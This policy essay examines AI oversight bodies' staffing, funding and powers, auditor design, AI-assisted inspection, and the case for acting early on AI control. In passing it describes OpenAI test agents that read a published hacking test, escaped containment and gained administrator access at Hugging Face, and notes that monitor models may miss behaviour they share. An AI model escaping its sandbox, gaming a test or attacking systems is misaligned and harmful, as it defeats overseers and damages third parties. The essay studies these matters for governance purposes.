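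The nuclear bargain explains why a promise to share AI's benefits may not satisfy these governments. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. More than half a century later, the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many of the other states feel cheated. An AI treaty that let a few countries build frontier models while everyone else accepted inspections would invite the same resentment. The Toda Peace Institute proposes giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting standards for tests and reports. This would be fairer and might produce better standards, because a country with weak hospitals or old government computers knows which failures it could not withstand.

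Sharing technology is also dangerous. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Giving members the weights of a powerful AI model would carry a similar risk, because nobody could take them back. Access over the internet is safer because the supplier can end it after a breach, but poorer countries may not want to rely on it for the same reason. When the American order of June cut off Anthropic's customers abroad, they had no say and no appeal. A treaty that offered access as a reward for accepting inspection would have to specify who may withdraw it, on what evidence, and how a country could challenge the decision.

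## The staff, money and access that oversight bodies need

An oversight body needs expertise, money, compute, legal authority and independence, and a shortage of any one can make the rest useless. A treaty that lets inspectors into a data centre achieves little if none of them understands what they find there. Similarly, a regulator with full legal authority but too few engineers can demand a safety report and be unable to judge it. Skilled evaluators without legal authority can examine a system only if the developer lets them. Staff who hope to work for the developer next may judge its safety report too leniently.

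Britain's AI Security Institute has expert staff and funding, but no law obliges developers to show it their models. When a reporter visited for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four specialists were trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described weeks of talks with the companies and the American government, in Scotland and at the UN, to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and by 12 October its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) pointed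 out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The European Union has the opposite problem. The Commission's AI Office can demand models and documents and impose fines, and a law adopted this year also lets it carry out on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It would still need American consent to inspect a laboratory in California. The office employs more than 140 people, but Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that only about 40 work in its safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office has far too few resources for its mandate.

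The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is short of money and authority. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut the laboratory budget of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 14%. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

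Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 inside a public technology agency, is smaller than the British one. It had about 30 people in late 2025, when the government said it wanted about 200. The table compares these bodies with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and OpenAI.

| Organisation | Money | Staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025; now more than 100 technical specialists | None |
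| US CAISI | $11 million a year; $28 million requested for 2027 | No figure in the budget slides | None; it tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its start | More than 140 | Demand information and models, inspect, order a withdrawal, fine |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of its host agency's budget | About 30 in late 2025 | None |
| US NRC | About $950 million a year | About 2,800 in 2025 | Over nuclear operators: license, inspect, shut down |
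| OpenAI | $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to press reports | Several thousand | Not applicable |

OpenAI was spending about $37 million a day on research and development in that half-year, and it has grown since. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would have lasted seven hours and the British institute's a little over two days. The comparison is a poor guide to what oversight should cost, because developers spend much of their money on the compute to build models, and testing a model takes far less. But it suggests that a company would probably outbid a government when both want to hire the same engineer.

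The AI bodies differ from the NRC more in their powers than in their size. The NRC oversees more than 90 power reactors and thousands of other users of radioactive material, so it has at most about 30 staff per reactor. At that ratio, ten frontier developers would need 300 overseers, not many more than the British institute already employs. AI may need a higher ratio, though, because a developer may release several models in a year, while a reactor's design stays much the same for decades. The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who can go almost anywhere on the site, and it recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates.

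### Pay, clearances and time

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance nationalities. In the autumn of 2025 it still had no head of its safety unit, and no lead scientific adviser about nine months after applications for that post had closed.

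The office now has a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 outside experts, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The two units most concerned with enforcement and with the risks of advanced models employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring them to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and the German MEP Axel Voss wants at least 200 in the compliance and safety units.

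The British institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. Transformer found that at least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025, so Britain has partly solved its shortage by taking staff from the EU. The institute also loses people. Its website listed Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, as chief scientist in June, but the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows him giving evidence on 13 October as co-founder of an organisation called Resolution. Other parts of the British government have more trouble hiring. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that about half the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled.

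Security clearances further limit whom oversight bodies can hire. Evaluators need them to work with classified intelligence on weapons or cyberattacks, and the American government's benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities is classified. The highest routine level of British vetting normally requires ten years' residence, which rules out many of the foreigners the institute could otherwise hire. In the United States, a top-secret clearance took about eight months in 2024, longer than some models stay at the frontier. An institute can limit classified work to a few people, but then most of its best engineers cannot check the most dangerous results.

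Evaluators with the right staff and documents may still have too little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a forthcoming model, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A statute could set a minimum testing period, but evaluators who rely only on a company's goodwill have to accept its timetable.

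Oversight bodies may also get no access at all. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee were worried in 2024 by reports that the British institute had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November. European officials were in a similar position this year with Anthropic's Mythos. Until their powers took effect in August, they could not require access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency relied on an offer from the company.

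### Countries without frontier developers

The leaders asked for every region to have access to trusted evaluation. The main existing means of providing it is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU founded under another name in November 2024. Only four of the Call's twenty countries (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) were founding members in their own right. Eight more belong to the EU, and the other eight, including Norway, South Africa and Türkiye, were not represented at the start.

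The network's members run joint tests, to which countries without a frontier laboratory can contribute knowledge of their own languages and conditions. In an exercise published in 2025, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A laboratory in San Francisco could easily miss a failure in Kiswahili, and Kenyan evaluators are better placed to judge how much harm the model's answer could do in Kenya.

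Such countries can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and with more access than most evaluators get to closed ones. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, so a small team with rented chips could start testing immediately. Small states could also pool their staff. Six Nordic and Baltic countries signed the Call, and one joint institute would probably serve them better than six separate institutes with a dozen people each.

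For closed models, they would depend on what others share. The public repository promised in Paris could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results, according to the text from the Government of the Netherlands. But a published test soon loses value, because developers can train on it, deliberately or not, and models can look it up. In July, OpenAI's agents had read the published version of the hacking test they were taking. The repository should therefore contain methods, old tests and results, while the network's members keep a reserve of unpublished tasks and share them under agreed security rules. Members outside the inner group would need a way to join it, or they would have only the tests that no longer work.

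### Larger public bodies or accredited auditors

Governments could close the gap in capacity by expanding their own institutes. The British government is doing so with the extra £120 million. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports the amount but not the period over which the institute will spend it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check developers' work and might be embedded in their laboratories (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

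A public body does not depend on developers' fees, but it has conflicts of interest of its own because its government usually wants the industry to grow. The NIST budget slides justify the increase for CAISI partly by citing "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That aim could conflict with CAISI's work, since it may have to report a flaw in an American product. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulation to the new NRC.

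Companies may also pay for public work. The British government is putting £100 million into a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Even if the laboratory does excellent work, its staff would find it hard to offend the companies that provide most of its resources.

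Officials and experts also move between government and AI developers. In September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) objected that Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, was taking a role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. A long ban on joining a developer after public service would reduce such conflicts, but it would also deter the engineers whom governments struggle to hire. Shorter bans, and a rule against evaluating a company while discussing a job with it, would deter fewer of them.

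Alternatively, a public authority could accredit private auditors, checking their competence and barring those who do bad work. Private firms can pay market salaries and grow faster than a ministry. But they cannot create expertise quickly, and Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's supervisory staff. Under the White House accord, each American company is due to hire an auditor by the end of December, with no accreditation system in place.

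Auditors have a reason to please clients who choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. The following year Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Congress responded by restricting what else auditors may sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect them.

An experiment in India suggests a better remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as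 compliant, and the plants cut their pollution.

AI companies' conduct is harder to measure than smoke, and with so few qualified auditors, random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three. The design would still combine the strengths of both approaches, because a public body would assign the auditors, repeat part of their work and keep the power to act on it, while private firms supplied most of the labour. Developers could fund it through a levy, as nuclear operators fund the NRC. A levy of half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 research spending would raise about $67 million a year, more than twice the administration's request for CAISI. The public body would need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.

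### AI tools for inspectors

AI can do some of the work that there are too few inspectors to do. Narayan told Parliament that officials in two British pilot programmes had used it to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in 548 collections of government code. Inspectors of AI companies face a similar volume of material. One person spending ten seconds on each entry would need about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to read a million of the message-board entries that OpenAI's agents left in July, but the outside investigators had six days.

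The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating, and a model might miss behaviour that it shares or rate it as acceptable. If inspectors use a rival company's model instead, they have to show one developer's secrets to another. Either company could withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June, and the company's filters might reject the evidence, as Hugging Face found in July. An open-weight model on the inspectors' own computers avoids these problems, but it would usually be some months behind the models they are inspecting. Inspectors should therefore use several models from different developers and look hardest at the cases where the models' results differ.

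They can also test the tools. If they hide 100 invented messages about escaping a sandbox in a company's logs and the AI finds 90, it probably misses about a tenth of messages like those. The test doesn't measure how often the AI misses kinds of message that nobody thought to invent. Rereading a sample of what the AI has passed as harmless gives only limited assurance. As with spot checks on training records, finding 300 clean entries makes it likely that fewer than 1% are bad, but in a million entries that could still leave nearly 10,000 bad ones.

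AI is therefore more useful for deciding where inspectors should look first than for declaring that a company has followed the rules. A person still has to ask an engineer why the team ignored an alarm, and decide whether the answer is believable. No tool can search logs that the company has not handed over, so a legal right to those logs becomes more valuable as the tools improve.

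## Whether control can be built before capabilities outrun it

An oversight body with good staff and full legal powers can still arrive too late. In the Call, as the President of the Republic of Finland published it, the leaders wrote that industry, governments and society "must act now". Their reason was that scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Set out in full, the argument for urgency has three premises and a conclusion:

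1. Dangerous capabilities are growing fast.
2. Effective control takes longer to build than the time left.
3. Control that comes after a certain point cannot undo the harm.
4. Governments must therefore act before the evidence is complete.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Governments could wait for better evidence if capabilities grew slowly, if a good law took only weeks to make, or if people could repair the harm afterwards and learn from it, as they did with aircraft and medicines.

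### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known evidence for the first premise is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators measure the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. They then run an agent on the tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length, which gives the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

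In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, largely in software, whose answers evaluators can check. The growth over a year follows directly:

12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10

If the trend holds, a government that passes a law a year late will face models that can do tasks ten times as long. The horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, instead of 27. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026), and at that rate it would grow a little more than threefold during a year's delay.

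METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, but this remains untested.

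Nobody knows how long the trend will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' compute. METR's November figure of 27 hours shows no slowdown yet. Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too conservative, because a model had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

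A model with a time horizon ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Reconciling a company's accounts might take a person a week and harm nobody, while an expert might need only minutes to correct a mistake in someone's recipe for a pathogen. The danger also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets are defended.

The horizon is an equally poor measure of AI's effect on the world. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, so the evaluators compare a model with a new contractor, not an experienced employee. Progress has been slower to appear on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue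 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" on such work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The writer Ramez Naam has the best objection to the first premise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work to compare the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmarks would predict. The predicted tasks were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam extrapolated the predictions from other benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. But the gap is too large to ignore, and a model with a 27-hour horizon will not replace an engineer for three days.

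An attacker can use a much less reliable model than an employer can. If a model succeeds at a break-in 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100), provided nobody notices the failures and blocks further attempts. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face in July failed, but the agents still gained administrator-level access. The benchmarks may therefore overstate AI's usefulness at work without overstating the risk of hacking.

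Growth could also speed up if AI improves AI research. METR concluded in its November assessment that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, though much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) took this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer than Davidson had thought, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow. Even with many AI assistants, researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. The first premise is thus well supported for software and hacking, but much less so for AI in general.

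### How long control takes to build

The European Union's AI Act is the best evidence for the second premise, because it is the most ambitious law of its kind and still took years to apply to frontier models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| December 2022 | National governments add general-purpose AI to their version, days after OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
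| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for developers of such models |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models begin |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The Act took five years and three months from proposal to enforcement. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would have grown about 500-fold in that period. A fairer starting point is December 2022, when governments first added general-purpose AI to the text, but enforcement still took more than three and a half years from then.

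Legislators have also postponed parts of the Act, though not its rules on general-purpose models. Under a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These are delays of sixteen and twelve months. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU postponed the rules without fixing them.

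The Omnibus is evidence that the EU can legislate quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and Parliament adopted it in June 2026. It also bans apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban takes effect this month, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

Other authorities have moved faster still. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into force in August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 under existing privacy law and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. In March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash, and the United States followed two days later. The Italian and aviation officials could act in days or weeks because they already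 had the power to act.

Legislating quickly also has risks. British MPs passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in about two months in 1991, after a series of attacks, and lawyers still cite it as a warning against hasty laws. It bans dogs by type, so owners and police argue in court about whether a dog's build matches a banned type, even though the dog may never have bitten anyone. California's SB 53 took a year from introduction to entry into force, but its threshold was too high to cover the first serious escape of AI agents.

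The second premise therefore holds for only some controls. Within a year, a legislature could require incident reports or give evaluators a right of access. Verification built into chips will take several years, and a treaty might take decades, as the nuclear one did after 1945. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of AI development deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools so that the world can slow development if it needs to, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

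How much time is left to build controls depends on the danger they address. Teige (2026) reports in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated AI researchers to overtake the best unaided human teams during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If that forecast is right, any control over automated research that takes two years to build will come too late, though if this happens a decade later than forecast, even a treaty might be ready in time.

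### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem behind the third premise. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and health experts warned of the danger within two years. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

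Imposing changes on AI companies and their customers is already becoming harder. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, the model had hundreds of millions of users. The company has since sold shares to the public, so many more people would now lose money if a regulator withdrew its best product.

Collingridge's dilemma also weakens the case for urgency, because early regulators may control the wrong thing. The Commission's officials had this problem in 2021, when they wrote a detailed law that classified AI by its uses. Within two years, the most important questions concerned models that were not built for any particular use.

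Sceptics can also object that nobody has shown where the point of no return lies. This summer's breaches were repairable, and regulators eventually made cars and medicines much safer after years of deaths. But the third premise does not require the point to be the same for every harm. For open-weight models, the point comes when the developer publishes the weights, which companies do several times a year. For an engineered pathogen, it would come soon after release. Nobody knows where it lies for a loss of control, and people might pass it without noticing.

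Collingridge advised regulators to favor decisions that are easy to reverse and systems in which mistakes show up quickly, rather than act boldly on a guess about the future. By that standard, a temporary limit on access to a model is a better early measure than a permanent ban, and publishing a powerful model's weights is one of the worst choices a developer can make without knowing the consequences.

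### The case for waiting and for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, made the most developed case against the whole argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because firms have to reorganise their work and regulators demand evidence. American factories, for example, took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the world over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt.

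The two researchers also reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that a leak or a foreign developer can defeat them anyway. They prefer resilience, the ability of a society to absorb shocks and recover. For example, defenders against fraudulent email rely on filters and secure browsers, not on preventing models from writing persuasive messages. Resilience works against every model, including stolen, foreign and open-weight ones.

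In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay, explaining that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. Two months later they published a list of shared views with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* had described AI taking over research extremely quickly. Both groups agreed that companies should be more transparent, that governments needed the capacity to follow what was happening, and that an AI system able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon. Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America on METR's November results, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks.

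The events of this summer support the argument for resilience but weaken the argument from slow adoption. Hugging Face's defences limited the harm from OpenAI's agents, but those agents came from an internal test, so they could do harm before any business adopted them. Slow adoption delays AI's benefits and its effects on jobs much more than it delays an attack.

Resilience also takes time to build. In 2016 the US government began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It published the first finished standards in 2024 and set a goal of moving federal systems to them by 2035. A hospital that cannot replace its computers quickly has the same problem as a legislature that cannot pass a law quickly. The second premise therefore applies to defences, and people who prefer resilience also have reason to start now.

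A government deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete has to weigh the cost of a needless rule against the harm that the rule could prevent during, say, a year of waiting. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and has an even chance of being needless, so that waiting saves $5 billion on average. If the harm would cost $2 trillion, waiting is the worse choice once the chance that the rule would prevent it during that year exceeds 0.25%. Nobody can measure that chance, and for a badly designed rule it is close to zero however great the danger. But the calculation shows why Teige is right that certainty is an impossible standard of proof. A rule that costs a tenth as much is worth having at a tenth of the probability, so cheap measures are easier to justify.

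### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics think the industry itself creates the sense of urgency. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They see this summer's hacking as fundamentally a security failure. A company can also benefit from the idea that its product is almost too powerful to control, because investors and generals may want to buy such a product.

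The critics are right to hold OpenAI responsible. Its staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, and nothing about the model excuses that. But the critics' account strengthens the case for outside control. If ordinary negligence caused the breach, governments can require better containment of tests without first settling any question about superintelligence.

The companies' motives are also a poor guide to whether they are right. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that executives called for a slower pace and that rivals backed them. All of them may want good publicity or rules that suit them, and many of the 1,386 employees probably own shares. But the UN's scientific panel, which has no product to sell, gave a similar warning. Borenstein and Peltz report that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the executives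 were right to say "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. Governments can accept the warning without letting the companies write the rules.

### The claim that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and a 2024 book that people could never fully control a system much more intelligent than themselves. This goes further than the concern that control will come late.

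Yampolskiy begins with a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. An aligned car works out that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to one, and under delegated control the car decides what is best without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy argues that the safer the car's behaviour becomes, the less the passenger decides. He also argues that no machine can follow every possible order, because a machine ordered to disobey can't obey without disobeying.

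*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, makes a more technical argument that no perfect, general test for harmful programs can exist. It draws on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. A program could be written to run some other program and then harm people if that one finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such a combination was harmful could also tell whether the first part would finish, which Turing proved impossible.

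The proof is sound, but it concerns a test that must work for every possible program. Engineers can choose which programs to build, and they can make sure a program stops by giving it a one-hour limit. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The paradox of the order to disobey shows only that some orders make no sense, whether they are given to a machine or a person.

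Yampolskiy also argues that even a tiny risk of failure becomes a certainty if a system runs for long enough. A constant risk of 1% a year does leave only a 37% chance of getting through a century without a disaster. But if engineers halve the risk every year, the total over all time never exceeds 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on). Whether control is possible in the long run therefore depends on how fast the risk falls, which we can learn only from experiments.

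These replies are less reassuring than they may seem. Nobody has proved a frontier model safe the way researchers proved seL4 correct, and nobody can even write a precise specification of "harmless". Control could still be impossible even if a proof of its impossibility fails. Yampolskiy reasonably wants developers to show that they can control a system before they build it, and a licence for training runs would require the same.

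His claim about controlling machines does not imply that governments cannot control the companies that build them. If he is right about superintelligence, controlling the companies matters more, because people would have to stop it from being built. Even if he is wrong, governments would still need rules for today's models, which his arguments barely cover.

### Rules that gain time

Legislators can write some rules now that take effect only if a model reaches a specified capability. For example, a rule might require a developer to suspend internal use of a model once it can carry out a certain kind of attack without help. People who doubt that models will soon be able to do this can still accept the rule, since it would impose almost no burden if they are right.

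The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If an ability grows exponentially, the safe trigger is the dangerous level divided by the growth expected while officials respond:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If a capability doubles every 3.6 months and a response takes six months, the capability grows about 3.2-fold in that time, so the rule should take effect at less than a third of the dangerous level. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the trigger should fall to about a seventh of the dangerous level. METR's time horizon does not measure danger, so it should not be used to set the trigger, but the same reasoning applies to any test of a dangerous ability that improves at a steady rate. Evaluators increasingly struggle to build tests hard enough for the best models, so the law should also specify what happens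 when a test's results are no longer clear. It could require the developer to treat the threshold as crossed until the developer shows otherwise.

Delegated powers let officials change the details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the governments object, normally within three months. In California, a state department will only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting in 2027. American regulators would need an especially clear mandate, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

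British drug law has a useful version of this power. Chemists were inventing new drugs faster than Parliament could ban them, so since 2011 the home secretary has been able to ban a substance for up to a year while scientific advisers study it. Parliament must approve the order within 40 sitting days, and the ban lapses unless the government makes it permanent. A similar law for AI could let a minister suspend a model or a type of experiment for 90 days, with published reasons and an appeal to a court. Officials could act on early evidence because a mistaken suspension would expire on its own. They might be tempted to renew suspensions repeatedly, so the law should limit renewals.

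Most review dates, which are meant to keep rules current, are too far apart for AI. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 schedules its first full review for August 2029 and then one every four years. At a doubling every 3.6 months, four years would bring growth of about 10,000-fold. This is not a forecast, but if the trend continued, a regulator that checked its thresholds every six months would be wrong by a factor of about three at most. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review does, but it is risky when they are deadlocked, because the protection disappears if they do nothing.

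The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines several of these designs. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the hole over Antarctica, and at first agreed only to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. They also scheduled regular scientific assessments and allowed members to tighten the limits for everyone by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. In 1990 they voted to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. They could start with weak limits because the ozone layer slowly recovers once emissions fall. A rule on publishing dangerous model weights would have to be strict from the start, because tightening it later would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.
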